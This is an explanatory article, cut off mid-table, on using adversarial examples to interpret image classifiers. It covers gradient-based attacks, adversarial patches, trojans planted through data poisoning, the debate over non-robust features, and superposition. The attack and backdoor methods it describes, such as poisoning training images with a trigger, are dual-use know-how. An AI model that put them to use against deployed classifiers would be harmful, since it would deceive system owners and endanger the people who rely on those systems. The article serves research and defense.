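# Adversarial examples as interpretability tools: finding the features that make image classifiers fail

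## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and trojans

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. A change to a photograph can be too faint for a person to see and still make the network identify it as an unrelated object. Most research treats this as a security problem. A smaller body of work uses adversarial examples for interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they arrive at their answers. To make an adversarial example, a computer searches for the change to the input that most changes the network's output. The result should therefore contain information about what the network responds to, including things its makers did not know about. Turning that result into something a person can understand and check has proved much harder than making the network fail.

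### From pixels to confidences

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "banana" and "toaster". The classifier receives each photograph as a list of numbers. A common format is 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers, often rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

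A neural network turns these numbers into an answer layer by layer. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard formula for layer i:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer (for the first layer, the pixels), wᵢ is a table of weights, and bᵢ is a list of constants. φ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The outputs aᵢ are the layer's activations, or latents. Researchers call a layer's latents an embedding when they use them as a compact summary of an image.

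The last layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax converts the scores s₁ to sₖ into confidences, positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ))

The network's answer is the class with the highest confidence. A feature is any property of the input that the network computes and uses in its decision. Some features are familiar things like stripes or wheels, but others may be statistical patterns in the pixels that have no name.

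Training sets the weights. A program compares the network's confidences with the correct labels, measures the error with a loss function, and computes the gradient of the loss: a list stating, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then nudges every weight in the helpful direction and repeats. An attacker runs the same calculation with the roles reversed. The weights now stay fixed, and the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels. For each of the 150,528 input values it gives the direction in which to move that value, and how much the move would help, to raise the score of whatever class the attacker likes. (This requires access to the weights, which someone inspecting their own network has.)

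### The attack as an optimization problem

In a targeted attack the attacker picks one wrong class in advance, the target class. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, state the usual version of the problem. Given an image x, a target class t and a size limit ε, find the perturbation δ that solves

maximize log P(t | x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i

where P(t | x + δ) is the network's confidence in class t on the altered image. The altered values must also remain valid pixel values. Without the size limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the photograph of a banana with a photograph of a toaster. The limit is there so that a person would still give the original answer, which is what makes the network's new answer wrong. A solution δ is an adversarial perturbation, and x + δ is the adversarial example.

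No formula solves this exactly for a deep network, so attackers approximate. A standard method is projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as alternating between taking a small step along the gradient and moving any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. An untargeted attack drops t and accepts any wrong class.

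Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a target class. They took assorted photographs that a well-known ImageNet classifier had labeled correctly and altered each one, hardly perceptibly, until the classifier labeled them all "ostrich". They also compared their perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. This suggests that the network tolerates large perturbations in most directions, and that the attack finds the few directions in which a small one makes it fail.

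Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes matter using a model with no hidden layers, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. An attacker who can change each input value by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Each change raises the score, so the total increase is ε × m × n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight.

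Put in the numbers for an ordinary photograph. Let n be 150,528, let m be 0.001, and let ε be 2/255, which is two of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. A single value contributes about 0.000008 to the score, which is nothing. All of them together contribute

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

and that is a lot. If the other scores stay put, softmax turns a rise of 1.18 into odds about 3.3 times as high, so a class with 30% confidence goes to about 58%. Now let each value move up or down by 2/255 at random. The pushes mostly cancel, and if every weight has magnitude 0.001 the typical change in the score is about 0.003, several hundred times smaller. This is the gap between noise and attack that Szegedy and colleagues had measured.

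If deep networks behave roughly like a linear model near any given image, a single gradient step should be enough to fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient. With an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, the method made a multi-layer network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

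The success of the method made the linear account popular, but in its strict form it appears to be false. Many networks divide input space into regions within which the output is exactly linear, and the account assumes that an image and its adversarial version share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that they lie in different regions, and that the path toward the adversarial example crosses more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. Many small pushes in the same direction still add up in any input with enough dimensions, but a deep network's behavior can't be predicted from one gradient the way a weighted sum's can.

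Existing defenses reduce accuracy or require more computation. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed designing accurate models that resist these attacks as an open problem. This is convenient for interpretability, because an analyst can expect to find adversarial examples in almost any ordinary classifier.

### From one image to every image

Each perturbation described so far was computed for a single photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one perturbation that would change the labels of nearly all images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest addition that would change it, adds that to the perturbation, and shrinks the total back to the size limit if necessary. With 10,000 training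 images and a limit of 10 brightness steps, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images across the six networks tested.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) states that the only technical difference between universal and per-image perturbations is that one vector has to work for all inputs. This difference matters more for interpreting the network, because a per-image perturbation can exploit an accidental detail of one photograph, whereas a universal one has to rely on something the network responds to across very different pictures.

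Brown and colleagues kept the universality and gave up on invisibility. An adversarial patch is a small synthesized image that causes a misclassification when someone places it on other images. Its pixels can take any value, and the limit applies to its area instead. The patch p solves

maximize the average of log P(t | A(p, x, l, r)) over images x, locations l and transformations r

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after applying r, a random rotation or change of scale. Because the average runs over all of these, the optimization favors patches that work regardless of background and position. The group printed one as a sticker. A network that had labeled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence labeled it "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay beside the banana.

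As a control, a picture of a real toaster pasted in at the same range of sizes did far worse than the patch at making the network classify the image as a toaster. The network therefore gives more weight to something in the patch than to the appearance of an actual toaster, but looking at the patch is not enough to determine what that is.

### Planted faults

All of these attacks work on a clean network, meaning one that nobody has tampered with. A trojan, which many papers call a backdoor, is a deliberately planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. The trigger is the feature that activates the trojan, such as a sticker, a visual style or an object.

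The most common way to plant a trojan is data poisoning, or tampering with the training data. In a simple example from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pasted a smiley emoji into about one in every 3,000 ImageNet training images, relabelled those images "bullfrog", and trained an existing classifier further on the result. The classifier then labelled photographs containing the emoji "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, whatever else they showed. This trigger is universal, meaning that it works on any source image. A class-universal trigger works on any image of one source class only, such as wallets.

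Researchers judge a trojan by its attack success rate and its clean accuracy. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines the first as the share of triggered test images that receive the target label, and the second as accuracy on unmodified images. An attacker wants both to be high. Gu and colleagues showed that a trojan can succeed with little loss of clean accuracy. They trained digit classifiers to read one digit as another when a single pixel in the corner was bright, and tried all 90 pairs of digits. The networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Their error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the trojan, and for some pairs it was lower.

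Testing a network on ordinary images does not reveal a trojan. If no test image contains the trigger, the trojan causes no errors, and a poisoned network can get the same score as a clean one. Adding more images of the same kind would not change that. The buyer of a trained network would have to test it on images containing the trigger, and only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

A trigger sticker and an adversarial patch can make a network misclassify a photograph in the same way, but they are made differently. An attacker makes a patch by searching for an image that fools an existing network, whereas a trojan's attacker chooses the trigger first and trains the network to respond to it. Because a planted trigger is a small change that sends many images to one class, searching for such changes might reveal it, a method called trigger inversion. The search can also find shortcuts that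 clean networks learned from ordinary data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on trojans, gives the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. A shortcut that someone can exploit like a trigger is called a natural vulnerability, and the report describes it as blurring the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

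### Knowing that a network fails and knowing why

An adversarial example proves that a particular change to the input alters the network's output. Researchers who use adversarial examples for interpretability hope that the change also identifies a feature, but often a person cannot tell which one.

Adversarial perturbations can be hard to interpret even when the model is simple enough to understand completely. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model without hidden layers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging perturbation for such a model can be computed exactly from the signs of its weights, and at an ε of 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A person viewing this perturbation as an image would not readily see how it relates to the difference between a 3 and a 7. Perturbations of deep networks are no easier to interpret. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) write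 in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that these typically look like random or mildly textured noise, from which it is hard to learn more than that the attack works. One proposed reason is that networks rely partly on non-robust features, which, unlike robust features, stop predicting the label after a small worst-case perturbation.

Feature attribution, also known as saliency, is a more familiar interpretability tool that avoids the noise, but it can only explain images the analyst already has. It scores the parts of an image by how much they influenced the output, often as a heat map. The method is closely related to adversarial attacks, and Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that both can use the same gradient. The gradient's large entries mark the pixels that matter most to the current answer, and following it is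 the fastest way, locally, to change that answer. If none of the analyst's photographs contains the smiley emoji, the heat maps can't reveal the trojan. If one does, the heat map might highlight the emoji, but by then the analyst already has a picture that the network classifies as a bullfrog for no visible reason.

Feature synthesis builds an input from scratch, such as an adversarial patch, to produce a chosen behavior in the network. The method may use ordinary photographs as backgrounds, but none of them has to contain the feature, so synthesis can in principle uncover a trigger that no defender has seen. However, the output is artificial, and Casper and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that machine-generated features are often hard to describe. Even when a person can describe one, it takes further testing to learn whether the network is reacting to the part the person recognized or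 to some pattern hidden in it.

There are two ways to address that difficulty. One is to limit the search to recognizable things. A robust feature-level adversary does this by perturbing the latents of an image generator instead of the pixels, so that the change appears as a visible feature and works under varied conditions. The other is to test the person's description using only natural images. In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes one natural image into another so that the classifier gives an unrelated wrong answer. Casper and colleagues saw colored circles in the synthesized patches that made their network mistake bees for flies, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network classified the result as a fly.

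## Training networks on adversarial images with changed labels

Most adversarial perturbations look like noise, so it is unclear whether they contain anything to interpret. On the "bug" view, a perturbation exploits a quirk of one trained network, perhaps caused by overfitting, and is unrelated to what the target class looks like. On the "feature" view, the perturbation adds a feature that is more common in photographs of the target class. Responding to that feature helps the network classify ordinary photographs, and the perturbation looks like noise only because people don't use the feature themselves.

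In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this by training new networks on images in which only the perturbation matched the label. Those networks could classify ordinary photographs, a result that started a dispute that was still producing new experiments in 2026.

### Useful features and robust features

The group defines its terms for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, whether or not a network uses it. One example is a measure of how furry the image is. The group rescales each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data so that features can be compared.

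A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for every image:

average of [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even at γ = 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

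The second condition is easiest to understand for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that its robust usefulness is then its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. If the attacker can change each value by at most ε, the penalty is

ε × (sum of the absolute weights) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum)

The numerator is the furthest the attacker can push the sum, and the denominator is how much the sum varies among ordinary images. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3 and the attacker can move it by half a standard deviation. Its robust usefulness is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so under attack it points to the wrong class. Features are vulnerable when they vary little among ordinary images compared with how far a small perturbation can move them.

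Goh also points out a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can qualify as useful and non-robust, even though neither feature is both. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. So the case for the feature view has to rest on the experiments.

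### Rebuilding a dataset from a robust network's features

The first experiment is meant to remove the non-robust features from a dataset. This requires a network that doesn't rely on them, and adversarial training is the usual way to get one. At each step, the training program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly, so a feature that an attacker can reverse helps little.

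Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They limited the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, to 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

They then rebuilt every training image. To rebuild a photograph of a cat, for example, they recorded the adversarially trained network's activations in the layer just before the class scores. They adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations, and labeled the result "cat". The starting image has no systematic relation to the label, so in principle only the features that the adversarially trained network uses remain predictive. As a control, they built a second dataset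 the same way from an ordinary network's activations. They then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training.

| How the network was made | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
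| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third network was trained without attacks, yet it withstood the weaker attack about half the time. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data, not only on the training method. The rebuilt images used for the last row still look mostly like their random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on them reached 87.68% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

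Later work found that the robustness in the third row is limited. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit of 8 brightness steps per value. The network trained on rebuilt images had 2.0% accuracy under attack, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Their analysis suggests that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features. This makes sense if a robust feature can be a combination of many fragile ones, because a dataset can't control which of them a network learns. The result also means that nobody has cleanly separated robust from non-robust features in a real dataset.

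### Learning "deer" from pictures of cats

The second experiment is the better known one. It tests the perturbations directly:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Pick a wrong target class for each training image. In one version the choice is random (and occasionally lands on the true class). In the other it is always the next class on the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
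3. Attack the classifier with 100 steps of projected gradient descent toward the target class, within the same small limit.
4. Save the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the saved images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set is a set of normal photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal. The test accuracies were:

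| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes used are dogs. If each of those classes had the same number of test images, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. Nothing in the relabeled training sets favors that answer, but the CIFAR-10 results are still easier to interpret.

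The next-class version supports the feature view. Every training image labeled "deer" shows a cat, so the new network can learn the label from either the visible cat or the perturbation. If it learns from the cat, it will label real cats "deer". If the perturbation is only an accident of the first network, learning from it won't help either, because real photographs of deer won't contain that pattern. The new network should then do no better than chance, whichever it learns from. Its accuracy was 43.7%, so the perturbations must contain something that photographs of real deer also contain.

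Two checks support this reading. When the group scored the same network against the shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat, the network got only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible animals. The group also repeated the procedure using an adversarially trained network in step 1. Small perturbations hardly change that network's answers, so the saved images should contain few reversed features. A new network trained on those images got 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned to label cats as "deer".

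The next-class version also addresses Goh's mixed features. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only its fragile, useless part. The useful part would still match the original animal, so the new network would learn the wrong label for that animal.

### How much of the accuracy comes from visible features

The random-target version is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests, because the attacks may also shift robust features slightly toward the new label. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabeling makes its original value unrelated to the new label, but an attack toward "cat" might raise it by 0.1 and an attack toward "dog" might lower it by 0.1. These changes are far too small to turn a dog into a cat, but a network could learn from them because they are consistent across thousands of images.

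Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by taking ten features from a robust linear classifier and training a linear model on the attacked images using only those features. With random targets, the model got 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share than his comparison implies. He calls 23.5% a weak lower bound because non-linear features might leak more. With next-class targets, the model got 6.81%, which is below chance because the robust features then point to the wrong answer.

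In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the result and explain that they designed the next-class version partly to rule out such leakage. The 43.7% is therefore the number to rely on. It seems to hold up reasonably well. In their 2026 replication, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version on five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the relabeled images reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy could again come from leakage, because the study had no next-class version.

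Their comparison with adversarially trained networks doesn't have this problem, and it shows how non-robust features may make a network less reliable. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. After corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. This suggests that the features a radiologist couldn't check are also the ones that fail when the scanner changes, although the test used artificial corruptions rather than a real change of hospital.

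### Perturbations that are only bugs

None of this shows that every perturbation contains predictive features. Nakkiran built ones that apparently don't. He trained one target network and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights, and then searched for a perturbation that minimizes

loss of the target network on the wrong class + average loss of the other ten on the true class

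The first term makes the target network fail. The second penalizes perturbations that also cause errors in the other ten networks, as a feature of the data presumably would. When each value could change by at most 8 brightness steps, these perturbations made the target network fail 98.6% of the time. They produced the same wrong answer in a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent.

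He then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned only the visible content. In his comparison run with ordinary perturbations, the scores were 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. The network still learned something from the perturbations, but it learned more from the visible animals, the reverse of the original experiment's result. When he limited the perturbation's length instead, the score was slightly higher on the true labels, at 33.2% compared with 27.3% on the shifted ones. Which kind of feature the network learns more from appears to depend on the details of the attack.

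Nakkiran also gives an example in which bugs arise from data with no fragile features in any reasonable sense. The task is to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve it and withstand very large perturbations. Nakkiran trained a deep network until it had memorized the wrong labels, and it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel value. The same network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data.

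Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their proposed link between features and transfer, the tendency of one network's adversarial examples to fool another. His perturbations don't transfer, and a new network learns nothing from them.

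Both kinds therefore exist, but an analyst also needs to know which kind an ordinary attack finds. Nakkiran needed an extra term in the loss to get pure bugs, which suggests that attacks find features by default. Crawford and colleagues measured how often that is true. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights and compared the four networks' average output before and after the perturbation. A score near 0 means that this output barely changed, so the perturbation is a bug of the attacked network. A score of 1 means that the output changed by as much as it differs between real images of the two classes.

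The answer depended on the strength of the attack. When the limit was 1 brightness step per value, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.10. At 3 steps the share was 39.6%, and at 8 steps it was 0.2%. The cutoff of 0.10 is arbitrary, and the score assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. But the trend is steep enough that someone who looks for the smallest perturbation that works will often find a bug that has little to do with what the network learned from its data.

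A test that needs little computation can also distinguish the two kinds of perturbation. The researchers applied the flips, crops, small rotations and color changes used in the network's training to the attacked images. Ordinary perturbations, at a limit of 16 steps, kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of those images went back to their original label.

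The next-class experiment is the hardest result to explain on the bug view alone, and the other evidence is less decisive. The feature view predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks, but networks trained on the same task could also develop the same defects. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which is expected if it removes useful features, but any strong constraint on training would do the same. A rival explanation is that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If so, they could be bugs and still occur in nearly every network.

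### Features that other training methods ignore

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature can help a classifier without being a real property of the objects. For example, a trojan's trigger predicts its label well in the poisoned training data. They propose that a real feature should be useful under many training methods, so they tested three more that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning matches different crops of the same image, masked image modeling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion training removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from each method.

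They used the rebuilt datasets from the first experiment and expressed each result as a fraction of what the same method achieves on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust dataset gave 0.645 with labeled training, 0.141 with diffusion training and 0.074 with contrastive learning. The robust dataset gave 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 for the same three methods, in that order. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

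Part of the gap may come from how the dataset was made. Its images look like randomly chosen photographs with faint changes, and only those changes match the labels. Training without labels does little to favor them over the obvious content. Still, another of their tests supports the conclusion. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, starting from pure noise so that the images had no obvious content. Contrastive learning on those images gave 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while labeled training gave only 18.71%, which suggests that each method has non-robust features of its own.

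For interpretability, though, it matters little whether such features count as "real". If a classifier relies on a shortcut that networks learn only when trained on labeled data, an explanation of the classifier has to include that shortcut.

### Why adversarially trained networks are easier to read

If non-robust features make networks hard to interpret, networks without them should be easier to interpret, and this seems to be true. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Tsipras and others that the gradients of robust networks, viewed as images, look more meaningful to people. In separate work in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found it much easier to visualize a robust network's internal features in a way that a person could describe. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adjusting an image to maximize a robust network's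 confidence in one class can produce a meaningful picture of that class, while doing the same with an ordinary network mostly produces noise.

Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation using a model simple enough to solve. Each image consists of a few independent measurements, and each measurement has mean +μ in one class, −μ in the other, and variance v in both. The best classifier gives each measurement a weight of μ/v. Suppose measurement A has μ = 1 and v = 1, while B has μ = 0.1 and v = 0.01. Both are equally predictive, since the class means are the same number of standard deviations apart. But the weights are 1 for A and 10 for B, so the gradient points almost entirely along B, where the two classes barely differ in absolute terms. An attacker would therefore mostly change B, and to a person, the gradient would look little like the difference between the classes.

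In this model, adversarial training replaces each variance v by

v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c grows with the size of the attack. With c = 0.25, the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights about 0.69 and 0.33. The gradient was at an angle of 79 degrees to the line between the class means, and now it is at 20 degrees. Adversarial training has made the classifier treat the precise but tiny measurement as if it were noisy.

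A different calculation explains why the gradients of robust networks also have fewer large entries. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for very wide two-layer networks and very small perturbations, adversarial training amounts to adding a penalty on the size of the gradient. When the attack can change each pixel value only by a limited amount, that size is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and penalties of this type tend to push many entries to zero. The same sum appears in Goh's formula for linear features.

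These networks can be readable without processing images as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The networks closely resembled one another, despite their different designs, but did not resemble the monkeys.

### Explaining a network that uses features without names

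Non-robust features also affect how networks classify unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a standard network and an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the standard network was right on 10.00% of them, presumably with help from non-robust features. Only the adversarially trained network was right on another 4.28%, and the researchers argue that non-robust features misled the standard network on these images. Filtering out fine detail corrected the standard network's answer on up to 31.8% of the images that it alone got wrong.

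Some of that recovery is due to how the images were selected. The standard network had failed on every one, so any change could only improve its score. In a more informative experiment, the researchers transplanted the fine detail from these images onto others that both networks classified correctly, and this produced the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. Whatever misled the network worked only in combination with the rest of the original photograph. If this is typical, analysts can't expect to isolate and catalogue such features one at a time.

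Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They apply this argument to methods that make explanations look cleaner by building in assumptions about what an image should look like. A smoother heat map is easier to understand, but it may be smoother because it leaves out features the network uses.

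"Meaningful to people" may be a looser condition than it sounds. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. They guessed correctly well above chance for most of the images. People can evidently sense something in some adversarial images that they would have trouble putting into words, though picking a label from a short list doesn't show that they can explain a network's decision.

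An analyst could train and study a robust network, whose features would be easier to describe. But that network would be about 4.4 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and it might not rely on the same features as the original. Alternatively, the analyst could attack the original network through an image generator, so that a person can see every perturbation. That search can find only features that people can describe, and none of these experiments measures what share of the network's features those are.

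## Adversarial examples in networks that store many features in few dimensions

The relabeling experiments show that perturbations often contain information about the target class, but they don't show what happens inside a network when an attack succeeds. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating some features produces a false signal for others. This signal, called interference, is usually small on ordinary images, but an attacker can search for an input that makes it large.

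### Five features in two dimensions

Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in a layer's latents. A layer with 512 latents can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes little interference between features if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

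Take a layer with two latents and five features, and space the features' directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that a small network learns this pentagon when each feature is present in 5% of inputs. To measure how active feature j is, a later layer can take the dot product of the latents with that feature's direction. If every direction vᵢ has length 1 and aᵢ is the activation of feature i, then

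reading of j = aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is the interference. The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0.31 for neighbors on the circle and −0.81 for features two steps apart. Now activate the two neighbors of feature 1 at 0.5 each and leave feature 1 out. Its reading is

0 + 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.31

Each neighbor is present but has a readout of only 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.81 ≈ 0.10. The latents are identical to those for an input that contains only feature 1, at 0.31, so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

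A threshold removes most of this error on ordinary inputs. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and replace negative results with zero, so a single feature at full strength no longer activates its neighbors. But if both neighbors of feature 1 are at full strength, feature 1 reads 0.62 and passes the threshold, while the neighbors each read 0.19 and are set to zero. An attacker can cause this error every time by activating both neighbors. If the features occur independently, though, the pair appears in about one input in 400, so preventing the error would reduce the training loss only slightly.

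With more features, each change can be much smaller. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. An attacker who changes each one by 0.02, in whichever direction raises the target's reading, increases that reading by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, as much as if the target feature were fully present. Small changes add up in the same way in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, but there they are changes to pixels rather than features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that perturbations look like noise because they mix many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

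### Changing the overlap in toy networks

The first evidence came from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list x of feature values into fewer latents and then tries to rebuild the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains the thresholds. Each column of W is one feature's direction, so WᵀW contains all the dot products from the formula above. The group varied the sparsity of the features, because these networks store more features when each one is rarer. They allowed attacks up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The group hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice.

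But sparsity affects how many features a network stores as well as how much they overlap. Storing more features gives an attacker more to manipulate, which might be enough by itself to make the network vulnerable.

Gorton and Lewis, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 latents. They trained 30 networks, varying the share of inputs that contained each feature from 100% down to 10%, and attacked them with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. They then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary networks on the same data. In one close comparison, the average interference between features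 was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

In this toy setting, changing the amount of superposition affects robustness, and training for robustness also changes how much superposition the network uses. But in both experiments the number of stored features changed along with their overlap, so neither rules out the number of features as the explanation for the link.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It was first posted in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input to its toy classifier lists evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into m latents and computes k scores from them. The researchers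 can recompute the right answer after every attack, so they know whether the network is wrong.

When m equaled k, the network gave each class its own direction at right angles to the rest, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With more classes than latents, accuracy under attack fell quickly:

| Accuracy under attack | 1 class per latent | 2 classes per latent | 3 classes per latent | 4 classes per latent |
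|---|---|---|---|---|
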